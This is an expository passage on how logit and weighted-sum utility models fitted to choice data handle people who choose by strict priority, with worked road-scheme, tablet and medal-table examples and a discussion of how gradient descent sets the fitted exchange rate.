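# Fitting weighted-sum utility models to people who choose by strict priority

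## Strict priorities, weighted sums and three tests of a fitted model

A person who chooses between two options by strict priority ranks their attributes by importance, takes the option that does better on the first attribute where they differ, and ignores all lower-ranked attributes. Economists call such preferences lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

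Most statistical models of choice instead multiply each attribute by a weight, add up the products, and predict that people are more likely to choose the option with the higher total. Economists, psychologists, market researchers and, more recently, developers of AI systems fit such models to records of what people chose. Some of those people may have been following strict priorities. What does the fitted model get right and wrong about them?

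### Two rules and a road budget

In *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) single out two features of the strict-priority rule. It is sequential, because the chooser looks at one attribute at a time, and noncompensatory, because a lead on a less important attribute never makes up for a deficit on a more important one.

A weighted sum is compensatory. It gives each option an additive utility,

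$$U = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n,$$

where the $x$'s are the amounts of each attribute and the $w$'s are the weights. As long as a weight is above zero, a large enough amount of its attribute can outweigh any given shortfall elsewhere.

Suppose a transport official ranks road schemes by lives saved and breaks ties by money saved. An analyst has a record of pairs of schemes and which one the official approved in each pair. The schemes in a pair differ by whole numbers of lives and whole millions of dollars, and the difference in money is at most $10 million.

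In one pair, a roundabout would save 3 lives and \$2 million, and a resurfacing job would save 2 lives and \$9 million. The official approves the roundabout because it saves one more life, without considering the \$7 million difference in savings. This is a conflict pair, meaning that the higher-priority attribute favours one option and the lower-priority attribute favours the other.

Suppose an additive chooser gives 5 points to each life and 1 point to each million dollars. The roundabout scores 3 × 5 + 2 = 17 and the resurfacing scores 2 × 5 + 9 = 19, so the resurfacing wins. The ratio of the two weights is the exchange rate, so this chooser will give up a life for anything over \$5 million. If we raise the points for a life to 12, the scores become 38 and 33. The additive chooser then picks the roundabout, as the official did, and nobody could tell from that choice alone which rule produced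 it.

Strict priority is also different from caring about only one thing. An official who cared only about lives would be indifferent between two schemes that save equally many, whereas an official who gives lives strict priority over money would choose the scheme that saves more money. Goswami and colleagues note that these two kinds of person can be hard to tell apart in choice experiments. In the road example, the analyst needs pairs of schemes that save the same number of lives to distinguish them.

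### From scores to probabilities

People are not perfectly consistent, so analysts rarely assume that the higher score always wins. They model the chance of each choice instead. For two options A and B, the logit model sets

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[U(A) - U(B)]}}.$$

Equal utilities give each option a probability of one half, a lead of 2 points gives the leading option about 88%, and a lead of 5 gives it over 99%. With 5 points for a life and 1 for a million dollars, the resurfacing job leads by 2, so the model gives a probability of about 88% that the chooser takes it.

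If we halve both weights, the exchange rate is still \$5 million a life, but the lead shrinks to 1 point and the probability to 73%. The ratio of the weights describes what a person would trade for what, while their overall size describes how reliably the person acts on that trade-off. Louviere and Meyer, in *Formal Choice Models of Informal Choices*, use imaginary shoppers to show how easily an analyst can confuse the two. A shopper whose true weight on quality is 1.5 gets an estimated weight of 0.9 if her choices are erratic and 2.85 if they are steady. An analyst who compared those estimates would wrongly conclude that the steady shopper cares about three times as much about quality.

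Several different assumptions lead to the logistic curve, so it is less arbitrary than it may look. In Louviere and Meyer's account, the analyst can add a random term to each option's utility for everything unobserved. If those terms are independent and follow an extreme value distribution, the logit formula results. Another assumption is that odds multiply, so that a person who favours A over B at 2 to 1 and B over C at 3 to 1 must favour A over C at 6 to 1. I. J. Good proposed this requirement in 1955, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows how it leads to the same model.

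The logit model is also called the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo described it in 1928 in a study of chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. In their form, each item has a positive strength $\pi$, and item $i$ beats item $j$ with probability $\pi_i/(\pi_i + \pi_j)$. Setting $\pi = e^{U}$ gives the logit formula above. The model is also the usual starting point for reward models, which developers train on human comparisons of AI outputs to score such outputs.

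### Continuity, and how a strict priority breaks it

A weighted sum relies on an assumption that decision theorists call continuity, which means roughly that no outcome is infinitely more important than another. The formal version is one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility in 1944. It says that for any bad, middling and good outcome, there is some probability at which the chooser is indifferent between the middling outcome for sure and a gamble that yields the bad outcome with that probability and the good one otherwise.

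The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) tests the axiom on a gamble that pays \$10 but carries some chance of death. Many people say that no chance of death, however small, would be acceptable for \$10. The entry notes that the same people would presumably take the small risk of crossing a street to pick up a \$10 bill.

The official breaks the axiom. Suppose a third scheme, a better-designed roundabout, saves 3 lives and \$9 million. She ranks it first, the original roundabout second and the resurfacing last. She can then choose either the original roundabout for certain or a gamble that gives the resurfacing with probability $p$ and the better roundabout otherwise. The gamble saves $3 - p$ lives on average. If she ranks gambles as she ranks schemes, by expected lives first, she rejects the gamble for any $p$ above zero, even one in a million. At $p = 0$ the gamble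 is the better roundabout and she takes it, so no value of $p$ makes her indifferent.

The additive chooser who gives a life 12 points has no such jump. The three schemes score 33, 38 and 45, and this chooser is indifferent when $p$ is 7/12, or about 58%.

In 1954 Melvin Hausner proved a theorem about expected utility without the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) presents it as showing that people who satisfy the other axioms still compare gambles by expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers, and they compare the lists in dictionary order. Within that framework, any preference that a single number cannot represent therefore takes the form of strict priority.

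Philosophers still disagree about whether a rational person may have such preferences. Some defend them as a way to think about catastrophic risks. Stefansson grants that many people feel continuity cannot hold in full generality, but objects that a lexicographic theory makes decisions hypersensitive to trivial differences in value. A strict ban on killing the innocent has a related problem, because very many ordinary acts carry some small chance of a death. An analyst fitting a model to records of choices does not need to settle the dispute, because the model has to describe what people do, whether or not it is rational.

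Continuity also has a version that concerns amounts instead of chances. Imagine that the roundabout's lead over the resurfacing shrinks from one life to a tenth of an expected life, then to a thousandth. The official sticks with the roundabout throughout. When the lead reaches zero she switches at once, for the sake of the \$7 million. Goswami and colleagues think the strict rule looks unreasonable mainly at this margin. Amos Tversky had proposed a softer rule in 1969, under which the lower attribute decides whenever the difference on the higher one falls below some threshold. But where options never differ by tiny amounts, Goswami and colleagues argue, the discontinuity does no harm. The official's record is of just that kind: it contains only whole lives, so the jump never shows in it. (With attributes that vary continuously, no single-number utility function can represent her ranking at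 all.)

### Why fit a sum to someone who may not add

Most analysts who fit weighted sums know that their subjects may not be adding anything up. They use the model "as if" it were true to predict choices.

Louviere and Meyer describe a 1987 experiment by Meyer in which people judged the strength of unfamiliar copper alloys from a few listed attributes and learned the right answer after each guess. After several rounds they predicted strength well, as if they had worked out the formula that linked it to the attributes. Meyer had asked some of them to think aloud, and a subset of these seemed to compare each new alloy with ones they remembered and gave no sign of using a formula. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to forecast the next judgment.

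The classic statement of this attitude is *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960), by the psychologist Paul Hoffman. He borrowed the term "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share a chemical formula but differ in crystal structure, so the formula alone does not tell them apart. He argued that a model could likewise predict a clinician's every judgment without anyone having discovered how the clinician thinks.

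In one of Hoffman's cases, a counselling psychologist explained in detail how he judged people's sociability from eight personality scores. He said he looked for overall patterns, gave weight to extreme values, and counted certain scores only in pairs. Hoffman built a model from that description, and its predictions correlated 0.88 with the psychologist's actual judgments. A plain weighted sum of the scores reached 0.91. This is a single judge, and Hoffman claimed only that the more elaborate model predicted no better than the weighted sum.

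Louviere and Meyer themselves set a limit on the "as if" defence. Simple linear models often predict well enough, but they can mislead an analyst who reads the weights as a description of what people want. Some researchers avoid the problem by deleting responses that look lexicographic, which Goswami and colleagues say has sometimes happened in health-care experiments. The analysts then learn nothing about the people who would not trade one attribute for another.

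### Fit, holdout and extrapolation

If the analyst justifies the model by its predictions, it matters which predictions the analyst checks. Suppose the official's record holds 200 pairs, and the analyst estimates the weights on 160 of them. In-sample fit measures how many of those 160 choices the model reproduces, and holdout prediction measures how many of the other 40 it predicts correctly. Extrapolation means predicting choices outside the range of the record, such as a choice between one extra life and \$40 million under a new budget.

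A model can pass the first two tests perfectly and fail the third. With weights of 12 for a life and 1 for a million dollars, a single life outweighs every money difference in the record, since none exceeds \$10 million, and money decides when lives tie. The model therefore gives the official's choice the higher utility in all 200 pairs, whichever 40 the analyst holds out. For a choice between one life and \$40 million, the model scores the money 28 points higher, so the logit formula predicts with near certainty that the official will choose the money, but the official chooses the life.

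Holdout tests are standard and useful. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), for example, compares linear and quadratic utilities person by person with five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of a person's choices takes a turn as the holdout. The quadratic version predicted better for 56 of 77 people on a kidney-allocation dataset, but for only 3 of 19 on a dataset from the charity 412 Food Rescue. Extra flexibility always improves the fit to the data used in estimation, so a holdout was needed to show that the quadratic version was fitting noise for most of the food-rescue group.

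A holdout guards only against noise, though. Busemeyer and Wang (2000) explain why in *Model Comparisons and Model Selections Based on Generalization Criterion Methodology*. The estimation sample and the holdout use the same set of conditions. As both samples grow, their choice proportions converge on the same values, so the model's errors on the two samples converge as well. With enough data, the holdout adds nothing to the in-sample fit. An analyst would learn nothing about money differences of \$40 million from ten thousand more pairs with differences under \$10 million.

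Busemeyer and Wang's remedy, which they call the generalization criterion, is to estimate a model on one set of conditions and test it, with the same parameters, on a different set. They tried it on choices between risky actions, which they simulated from a model fitted to college students' choices. They estimated three other models on 17 conditions with small to medium payoffs, then tested how well each predicted the choices in 12 conditions with large payoffs.

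| Model | Error score on small and medium payoffs | Error score on large payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| One parameter | 840.8 | 6,420 |
| Six parameters | 44.8 | 74,216 |
| Two parameters, with a term for the variability of payoffs | 176.8 | 272 |

Lower is better in both columns. The first score penalizes extra parameters and serves much the same purpose as a holdout test. The six-parameter model clearly did best on that score, but it came last by a wide margin on large payoffs. A weighted sum of lives and money is far less flexible, so it may not fail as badly. But the one-parameter model was even less flexible and also did badly because, like the six-parameter model, it left out the variability that was driving the choices.

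*Comparison of decision learning models using the generalization criterion method* (2008) applies the same idea to eight models of learning, estimating each participant's parameters on one gambling task and testing them on another. Busemeyer and Wang insist that the new conditions be ones for which the rival models make different predictions. To distinguish the official from the 12-point model, the test must include at least one choice between a single life and more than \$12 million.

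## When a weighted sum can reproduce a strict priority exactly

The additive chooser who gives 12 points to a life matches the official on every pair in the record because the differences in money are small enough. This can happen with any number of attributes, and there is an exact condition for when it does.

### Yes/no attributes

The condition is simplest when each attribute is either present or absent. Suppose the official asks three questions about each proposal, in order of priority: whether it fixes a known accident spot, whether it is within budget, and whether it will be finished this year. Each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0.

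If we number the attributes from most to least important, a weighted sum ranks all possible schemes as the official does if, and only if, each weight is larger than all the lower weights put together:

$$w_i > w_{i+1} + w_{i+2} + \dots + w_n.$$

The last attribute has no weights below it, so its own weight only has to be above zero. Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* calls such weights noncompensatory and gives 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 as an example.

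Laura Martignon and Ulrich Hoffrage published the result in 1999 and 2002, in work on how people make guesses rather than on what people want. *One-Reason Decision Making* (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008) states it for a rule called Take The Best. Someone using the rule to guess which of two cities has more homelessness checks the most reliable clue first, stops at the first clue on which the cities differ, and ignores the rest. This is strict priority applied to evidence, and the arithmetic is the same.

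If two schemes first differ on attribute $i$, the attributes above it cancel out of the difference in their scores. Attribute $i$ puts the scheme that strict priority favours ahead by $w_i$. Each lower attribute can reduce that lead by at most its own weight, so together they can reduce it by at most $w_{i+1} + \dots + w_n$. The condition makes this sum less than $w_i$, which is enough to ensure that the favoured scheme keeps the higher score.

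The condition is also necessary. Strict priority picks a scheme that has only attribute $i$ over one that has every attribute ranked below $i$ and no others. If $w_i$ is no larger than the sum of the weights on those lower attributes, the weighted sum does not score the first scheme higher.

Weights of 4, 2 and 1 meet the condition, since 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1. They put the eight possible schemes in this order:

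| Fixes an accident spot | Within budget | Finished this year | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 7 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 6 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 4 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 |
| No | No | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | No | 0 |

This is exactly the official's order. The important comparison is in the middle, where a scheme that only fixes an accident spot scores 4 and a scheme that has everything else scores 3. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, they would tie. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the scheme that has everything else would score higher, 5 to 4.

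If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rows read 111, 110, 101 and so on, which are the numbers from 7 down to 0 in binary. Decimal numbers work the same way. We can tell that 200 is larger than 199 from the first digit alone, because the last two digits can add at most 99. Kohli, Boughanmi and Kohli (2019) use this property in *Randomized Algorithms for Lexicographic Inference* to turn strict-priority rules into binary scores, so that they can search for the rule that best matches a shopper's choices.

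A person's choices can therefore fit an additive formula even if the person makes no trade-offs. For this reason, *Greedoid-Based Noncompensatory Inference* (Yee, Dahan and colleagues, 2007) reserves "compensatory" for additive models whose weights allow lower-ranked attributes to make up for the lack of a higher-ranked one.

### How skewed the weights become

Powers of two are the smallest weights that keep any two different schemes at least one point apart. The ratio of the largest weight to the smallest is 4 for three attributes, 512 for ten and 524,288 for twenty.

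The ratios can be roughly half as large if the weights barely meet the condition. For three attributes, weights of 2.02, 1.01 and 1 would do. But a scheme with only the top attribute then leads a scheme with the other two by just 0.01 points, so the logit model ranks them correctly but gives the official's choice a probability of only 50.25%. A lead of 5 points is enough to raise that probability to at least 99%, and multiplying the powers of two by 5 guarantees such a lead in every possible pair. With twenty attributes, the top weight is then more than 2.6 million.

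Researchers have used such weights directly when there are few attributes. Yee and colleagues describe an experiment in which the psychologist Arndt Bröder offered people options with four yes/no attributes. He compared an unrestricted additive model with one whose weights halved at each step, so the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest was 8 to 1. He classified 28% of 40 participants as noncompensatory and could not classify the rest. Yee and colleagues' own study used smartphones with 16 yes/no features, for which they put the ratio at 32,768 to 1. They warn that a ratio this large severely strains any regression-like procedure.

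The ratio is less extreme if a person has strict priorities over only a few features. Yee and colleagues cite Gilbride and Allenby, who analyzed camera choices and estimated that 58% of people screened cameras on a single feature, 33% on two and 2% on three. A model of such a person may need one or two very large weights, but not a sequence of sixteen doublings.

Weights are also rarely noncompensatory unless someone designs them to be. Şimşek fitted linear models to 51 datasets from fields such as medicine, sports and transportation, to predict which of two objects ranked higher on some outcome. When every attribute was reduced to yes or no, an average of 17% of the fitted models had noncompensatory weights, and in 32 of the datasets fewer than 1% did. These models predicted outcomes rather than preferences, but they give some idea of how demanding the condition is. The condition guarantees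 that the weighted sum and the strict priority rule agree on every possible pair, but they can agree on most pairs without it.

### Attributes with several levels

Many attributes have more than two levels. In *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, Kohli and Jedidi (2007) worked out when a linear utility can represent a strict priority over such attributes. Their solution uses a number system in which the radix, the number of values a digit can take, varies from digit to digit.

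Clock times follow a strict priority of hours, then minutes, then seconds, and a weighted sum reproduces that order. Seconds run from 0 to 59, so a minute has to count for 60 seconds, and an hour for 60 × 60 = 3,600. The time 2:00:00 is later than 1:59:59 because the minutes and seconds can never add up to a whole hour. In general, each attribute's weight is the product of the numbers of levels of all lower-priority attributes.

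In Kohli and colleagues' study of tablet computers, storage came in four sizes (16, 32, 64 and 128 GB), memory in three (1, 2 and 4 GB) and battery life in three (7, 8 and 9 hours). Suppose a shopper ranks these attributes in that order, and the levels of each are numbered from 0 upward. Battery life gets a weight of 1. Memory gets 3, because battery life has three levels, and storage gets 3 × 3 = 9.

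A tablet with 64 GB of storage and the worst memory and battery life scores 2 × 9 = 18. A tablet with 32 GB and the best of both scores 9 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 17. The shopper picks the tablet with more storage, which also has the higher score. Each of the 36 possible tablets has a different whole-number score from 0 to 35.

These weights apply to numbered levels. An analyst may prefer to enter the attributes in their own units, and then two quantities matter for each attribute: the smallest difference that can occur between two options, which we can call its step $s$, and the largest, which we can call its range $R$. The weighted sum copies the strict priority if, for every attribute,

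$$w_i s_i > w_{i+1}R_{i+1} + w_{i+2}R_{i+2} + \dots + w_nR_n.$$

As before, the higher attribute gives a lead of at least $w_is_i$, and the right-hand side is the most by which the lower attributes can reduce it.

In the tablet example, storage has a step of 16 GB, memory has a step of 1 GB and a range of 3 GB, and battery life has a range of 2 hours. Suppose an hour of battery life is worth 1 point. A gigabyte of memory must then be worth more than the 2 points battery life can contribute, say 3 points. Together, memory and battery life can contribute at most 3 × 3 + 2 = 11 points. A weight of 0.7 per gigabyte of storage outweighs them, since 16 × 0.7 = 11.2. The shopper's top priority therefore has the lowest of the three weights. An analyst looking for one huge weight would miss the strict priority, because the size of a weight means little without the attribute's units, step and range.

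People can also give priority to single levels instead of whole attributes. A shopper might first want a price of at most \$199, then an iPad, then at least 64 GB. We can treat each as a yes/no question and use doubling weights again. In their data on personal computers, Kohli and Jedidi found that two-thirds of people followed some kind of lexicographic rule, but only one in five followed the standard one. The choice between levels and whole attributes affects how skewed the weights must be. Yee and colleagues' 16 smartphone features were the levels of seven attributes, three with four levels and four with two. Ranking the seven whole attributes, starting with one that has four levels, would require a top weight of only 256, compared with 32,768 for sixteen doubling weights.

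The Olympic medal table uses strict priority, ranking countries by gold medals and breaking ties by silver, then bronze. Hnatiienko uses it to show how to recover weights from a finished ranking. At the 2024 Paris Games, the Netherlands won 15 gold, 7 silver and 12 bronze medals. Great Britain won 14 gold, 22 silver and 29 bronze, and ranked one place lower. If a gold counted for 3 points, a silver for 2 and a bronze for 1, Britain would lead by 115 to 71. For a weighted sum to keep the Netherlands ahead, one gold has to be worth more than 15 silvers and 17 bronzes combined, which is more than 32 bronzes even if a silver is worth no more than a bronze.

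Hnatiienko's method sets the weight of the least important attribute to 1 and works upward. At each stage it finds the neighbouring pairs in the ranking where the lower-placed option scores better on a less important attribute. It calculates how large the more important attribute's weight must be to keep each pair in order, then sets that weight slightly above the largest of those values. Checking neighbouring pairs is enough, because if every country outscores the one directly below it, the whole table is in order. The resulting weights reproduce this table, but they may fail at a later Games where some country wins one gold fewer than another but has an even larger lead in silver.

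### Where no utility function works

All these examples have a finite number of levels. In 1954 Gérard Debreu showed that no utility function can represent a strict priority over two attributes that vary continuously. His result covers every function that gives each option a single real number, not just weighted sums. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, calls these preferences "Debreuvian" to distinguish them from other kinds of lexicographic ordering.

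There is a short proof. Suppose that road schemes can save any expected number of lives, including fractions, and that some function $U$ gives higher numbers to the schemes the official prefers. For each number of lives $x$, consider two schemes that both save $x$ lives, one of which saves no money and the other \$1 million. The official prefers the scheme that saves money, so

$$U(x, 0) < U(x, 1).$$

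For every $x$, these two values are the ends of an interval of numbers. The intervals cannot overlap. If $y$ is even slightly larger than $x$, the official prefers $y$ lives and no money to $x$ lives and \$1 million. So $U(x,1) < U(y,0)$, and the whole interval for $x$ lies below the interval for $y$.

Every interval contains a rational number (a fraction of two whole numbers), so we can pick one from each. Since the intervals do not overlap, each value of $x$ gets a different fraction. We can arrange all the fractions in a numbered list, but Georg Cantor proved that no such list can contain all the real numbers. There are therefore too few fractions to give each value of $x$ a different one, so $U$ cannot exist.

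The proof uses only two amounts of money, zero and \$1 million, so the result still holds when the range of the lower-priority attribute is limited. The higher-priority attribute causes the problem because it has uncountably many values, and each one requires a separate gap in the utility scale to fit the differences in money.

Mandler gives a more general condition, due to Garrett Birkhoff and Debreu. A preference has a utility function exactly when there is a list of options, possibly infinite, such that whenever a person strictly prefers one option to another, some option on the list ranks between them or ties with one of them. The official's preference fails this test because any option that ranks between $x$ lives with no money and $x$ lives with \$1 million must also save exactly $x$ lives, so the list would need a separate entry for every real number $x$.

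Such preferences can still be simple. In 1960 John Chipman proposed representing a preference by a sequence of utility functions, where the first function that distinguishes two options decides between them. The official needs only two, one for lives and one for money. Mandler therefore argues that economists should not treat the existence of a single utility function as the sign that a preference is easy to represent. *Coordinate-free utility theory* (2025) presents a framework that recovers the standard utility over several attributes, and shows that the same construction is impossible for a set of lexicographic preferences.

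### A smallest step and a limited range

Jedidi and Kohli (2008) state in *Inferring latent class lexicographic rules from choice data* that no utility function can represent a strict priority over continuous attributes, but a linear model with suitable constraints can represent one over discrete attributes. Here, "discrete" must mean having a finite number of levels. Whole dollars are discrete, but if there is no limit to how many a scheme can save, no fixed weight on lives is large enough to ensure that lives always take priority.

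For a weighted sum to copy a strict priority over lives and money, two things have to be true. Differences in lives must have a smallest possible size, and differences in money must have a largest. The inequality for steps and ranges then becomes

$$\frac{w_{\text{lives}}}{w_{\text{money}}} > \frac{R_{\text{money}}}{s_{\text{lives}}}.$$

The left-hand side is the exchange rate. The right-hand side grows without limit if the range of money grows or if the step in lives shrinks, so the weighted sum fails when either condition fails. But for utility functions in general, the two failures have different consequences:

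| Lives saved | Money saved | Can a weighted sum copy the priority? | Can any utility function? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | \$0 to \$10 million | Yes | Yes |
| Whole numbers | No upper limit | No | Yes |
| Any amount | \$0 to \$10 million | No | No |

In the middle row, a curved function works where a straight one does not. If $L$ is the number of lives and $M$ is the money saved in millions, one such function is

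$$U = L + \frac{M}{1 + M}.$$

The money term rises with every extra dollar but never reaches 1, so no amount of money can add as much to the score as one more life. An analyst who suspects a strict priority over whole lives could therefore keep a single score and give up only the constant weight on money. In the bottom row, by Debreu's argument, no change in the function's shape would help.

A weighted sum can reproduce any actual record of strict-priority choices, despite Debreu's theorem. A record contains a finite number of pairs, so it has a smallest nonzero difference in lives and a largest difference in money, even if both attributes are continuous. A high enough exchange rate will therefore reproduce every choice, although the rate may have to be enormous. If money differences go up to \$10 million and the smallest nonzero difference in lives is a tenth of an expected life, the rate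 has to exceed \$100 million per life to guarantee this. If the smallest nonzero difference is a thousandth of a life, the rate has to exceed \$10 billion per life.

In the official's record the step is one life and the range is \$10 million, so any exchange rate above \$10 million per life reproduces all 200 choices. At exactly \$10 million, the model would score one extra life and an extra \$10 million equally. At \$9.5 million it would score the money higher, though it would still rank the roundabout and the resurfacing job correctly, because they differ by only \$7 million. If no pair in the record set one life against the full \$10 million, a somewhat lower rate would also reproduce every choice.

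Rates of \$11 million, \$100 million and \$1 billion all yield the same 200 choices. The rate must be finite because the official uses money to break ties, so money must have a weight above zero. Every finite rate above \$10 million fits the choices, so the figure an analyst reports depends on the estimation procedure.

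## What estimation does to the weights of one consistent chooser

Analysts usually estimate weights by maximum likelihood, looking for the weights that give the recorded choices the highest joint probability, but no such weights exist for someone as consistent as the official.

### Why no finite weights fit best

Weights of 12 points for a life and 1 for a million dollars reproduce all the official's choices. The closest pair under these weights sets one life against \$10 million. The life leads by only 2 points, so the model gives her choice a probability of 88%. Doubling both weights raises the lead to 4 points and the probability to 98%, and tripling them raises the probability to 99.75%. The probability of her choice also rises in every other pair, because every lead already favours the scheme she chose. The joint probability therefore keeps rising towards 1 without reaching it, so any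 weights that reproduce all her choices fit worse than the same weights doubled.

Statisticians call this condition separation. The standard reference, Albert and Anderson (1984), *On the existence of maximum likelihood estimates in logistic regression models*, defines three categories that software manuals such as SAS's *The HPLOGISTIC Procedure* still use. Under complete separation, some set of weights puts every chosen option strictly ahead. Under quasi-complete separation, some set of weights never puts a chosen option behind, but leaves at least one pair tied. The third category, overlap, covers all other cases and is the only one that gives finite estimates.

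Software usually reports numbers anyway. Kessels, Jones and Goos explain in *Using Firth's method for model estimation and market segmentation* that a program stops once the likelihood is barely improving, so the weight it prints depends on the stopping rule. They asked 448 people to make 12 choices each among pay packages and fitted a separate logit model to each person. The choices of 386 people (86%) were separated.

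Some of that 86% may not have had strict priorities, because a model with eight weights can often reproduce a dozen choices perfectly, however the person made them. Kessels and colleagues also simulated people who added up weighted attributes and made random errors. When a simulated person made 12 choices between two options, almost every record was separated. With 18 choices among three options, 15% or about 30% of records were still separated, depending on the questionnaire.

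Separation leaves the overall size of the weights unbounded, but the choices still restrict their ratio, which must exceed \$10 million per life for the official. Giesen, Laue and Nimczick, in *Measuring a Lexicographic Bias in Linear Conjoint Analysis Models*, describe the region of weights that meets such a restriction as a cell, in which all the weights rank the options identically.

### The exchange rate that gradient descent approaches

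Many programs fit the model by gradient descent. They start from some initial weights and repeatedly adjust them a little in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the joint probability. On separated data the weights grow forever, but Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that their ratios settle down. They approach the ratios of the weights that solve this problem:

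$$\text{minimize } w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_n^2 \quad \text{so that the chosen option leads by at least 1 point in every pair.}$$

The solution is called the maximum-margin direction because, among all weights of a given overall size, it makes the smallest lead as large as possible. Estimation leads to this direction because a pair's contribution to the loss shrinks exponentially as its lead grows. Once the weights are large, the pairs with the smallest leads account for nearly all the remaining loss, so almost every further adjustment widens those leads.

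For the official, only two kinds of pair matter. One sets a single life against \$10 million, and the other has equal lives and a difference of \$1 million. If $w_1$ is the weight on a life and $w_2$ the weight on a million dollars, the two requirements are

$$w_1 - 10w_2 \ge 1 \quad \text{and} \quad w_2 \ge 1.$$

The smallest $w_2$ allowed is 1, which requires $w_1$ to be at least 11. With these weights, every other pair already has a lead of at least 1 point. The fitted exchange rate therefore approaches \$11 million, and the model scores any larger amount above a life.

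The official has no such figure in mind. The 11 is the 10 from the largest sum that she turned down for one life, plus the 1 from the smallest sum that ever decided a tie. In general, if $M$ is the largest money difference that one life outweighed and $m$ is the smallest that broke a tie, the requirements become $w_1 - Mw_2 \ge 1$ and $mw_2 \ge 1$, and the rate is

$$\frac{w_1}{w_2} = M + m.$$

If the closest tie in the record had involved a difference of \$3 million, the model would have valued a life at \$13 million.

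The same reasoning gives the weights for yes/no attributes. With three attributes and every possible pair in the record, the least important attribute needs a weight of at least 1. The second must exceed that by 1, so it needs 2. The first must exceed the other two combined by 1, so it needs 4, which gives the doubling weights again. For the tablet shopper, the same steps give 1 for battery life, 3 for memory and 9 for storage, matching the clock-style number system. Complete data can therefore lead an ordinary fitting procedure to noncompensatory weights that nobody specified in advance.

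The weights approach the maximum-margin direction slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls roughly in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, while the distance from that direction usually falls only in proportion to $1/\log t$. Going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves that distance.

Suppose a small record has 31 pairs of schemes. In ten of them, lives are equal and the money differs by \$1 million, \$2 million and so on up to \$10 million. In the other 21, one scheme saves one more life, and its savings range from \$10 million less than the other scheme's to \$10 million more. If the weights start at zero, the first step makes them proportional to the total leads of the chosen schemes, which are 21 lives and \$55 million. The exchange rate after one step is \$21/55 million a life, or about \$380,000. With a step size of 0.005, the rate is about \$11.6 million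 after a million steps and \$11.2 million after a billion, according to Soudry and colleagues' formulas.

More encouragingly, Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, finds that the weights point roughly in the maximum-margin direction much sooner than the slow rate suggests. Bao measures closeness by the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which equals 1 when they coincide. But weights can have a cosine close to 1 and still give very different exchange rates. Weights of 5 and 1 have a cosine of 0.994 with weights of 11 and 1, yet they imply a value for a life less than half as large and get half of the conflict pairs in the small record wrong.

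Developers often train models with other procedures, such as Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight and can approach a different direction. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that under certain conditions Adam first nearly maximizes a margin that depends only on the size of the largest weight, and turns to the sum-of-squares version much later. In the road example both versions give 11 to 1, because each weight is already as small as the requirements allow. That argument does not cover Adam when it processes one choice at a time, because the margin it maximizes then depends on the dataset, as *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows.

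Ever larger weights don't turn the model into a strict-priority chooser either. As the weights go from 11 and 1 to 1,100 and 100, the model becomes perfectly reliable at choosing the option with the higher weighted sum, but the exchange rate stays at \$11 million per life. *Mixed Logit and Pure Characteristics Models* (Lu and Saito, 2021) shows how to approach strict priority by giving the higher attribute a weight of $n^2$ and the lower one a weight of $n$, then letting $n$ grow. The ratio of these weights is $n$, so the exchange rate goes to infinity. Gradient descent on the official's choices increases the weights but leaves the exchange rate near \$11 million.

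### When the questionnaire leaves out the hard pairs

The \$11 million figure depends on the record containing a pair that sets one life against the full \$10 million. If the hardest such choice was instead the roundabout against the resurfacing job, with \$7 million at stake, the rate is 7 + 1, or \$8 million. The model then wrongly predicts that the official would give up a life for \$9 million. This error is easy to miss because the record can still contain differences of \$9 million, in pairs where lives are equal or both attributes favour the same scheme.

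The official's rule stays the same in every row of this table. Only the pairs that the analyst showed her change.

| Pairs in the record | Weight on a life | Weight on \$1 million | Fitted exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds, with money differences up to \$10 million | 11 | 1 | \$11 million |
| As above, but no single life against more than \$7 million | 8 | 1 | \$8 million |
| No conflict pairs | 1 | 1 | \$1 million |
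| No pairs with equal lives | 1 | 0 | No sum is enough |
| Only conflict pairs | 0.5 | −0.5 | Savings count against a scheme |

The third row assumes that some pairs differ by one life and have equal savings. Without conflict pairs, any positive exchange rate reproduces the official's choices, and the fitting procedure happens to settle on \$1 million. In the fourth row, the analyst would conclude that she cares only about lives. The record in the last row contains only conflict pairs, and she always picks the scheme that saves less money, so an analyst who had not required positive weights would infer that she dislikes savings.

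With three yes/no attributes, leaving out one pair can change the estimated weights. The crucial pair compares a scheme that only fixes an accident spot with one that is within budget and finished this year but does not fix a spot. Without that pair, the first attribute's weight must exceed the second's by at least one point, but it need not exceed the sum of the second and third. The maximum-margin weights therefore change from 4, 2 and 1 to 3, 2 and 1. The new weights reproduce the other 27 pairs but give the two schemes in the missing pair equal scores.

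### When the official makes mistakes

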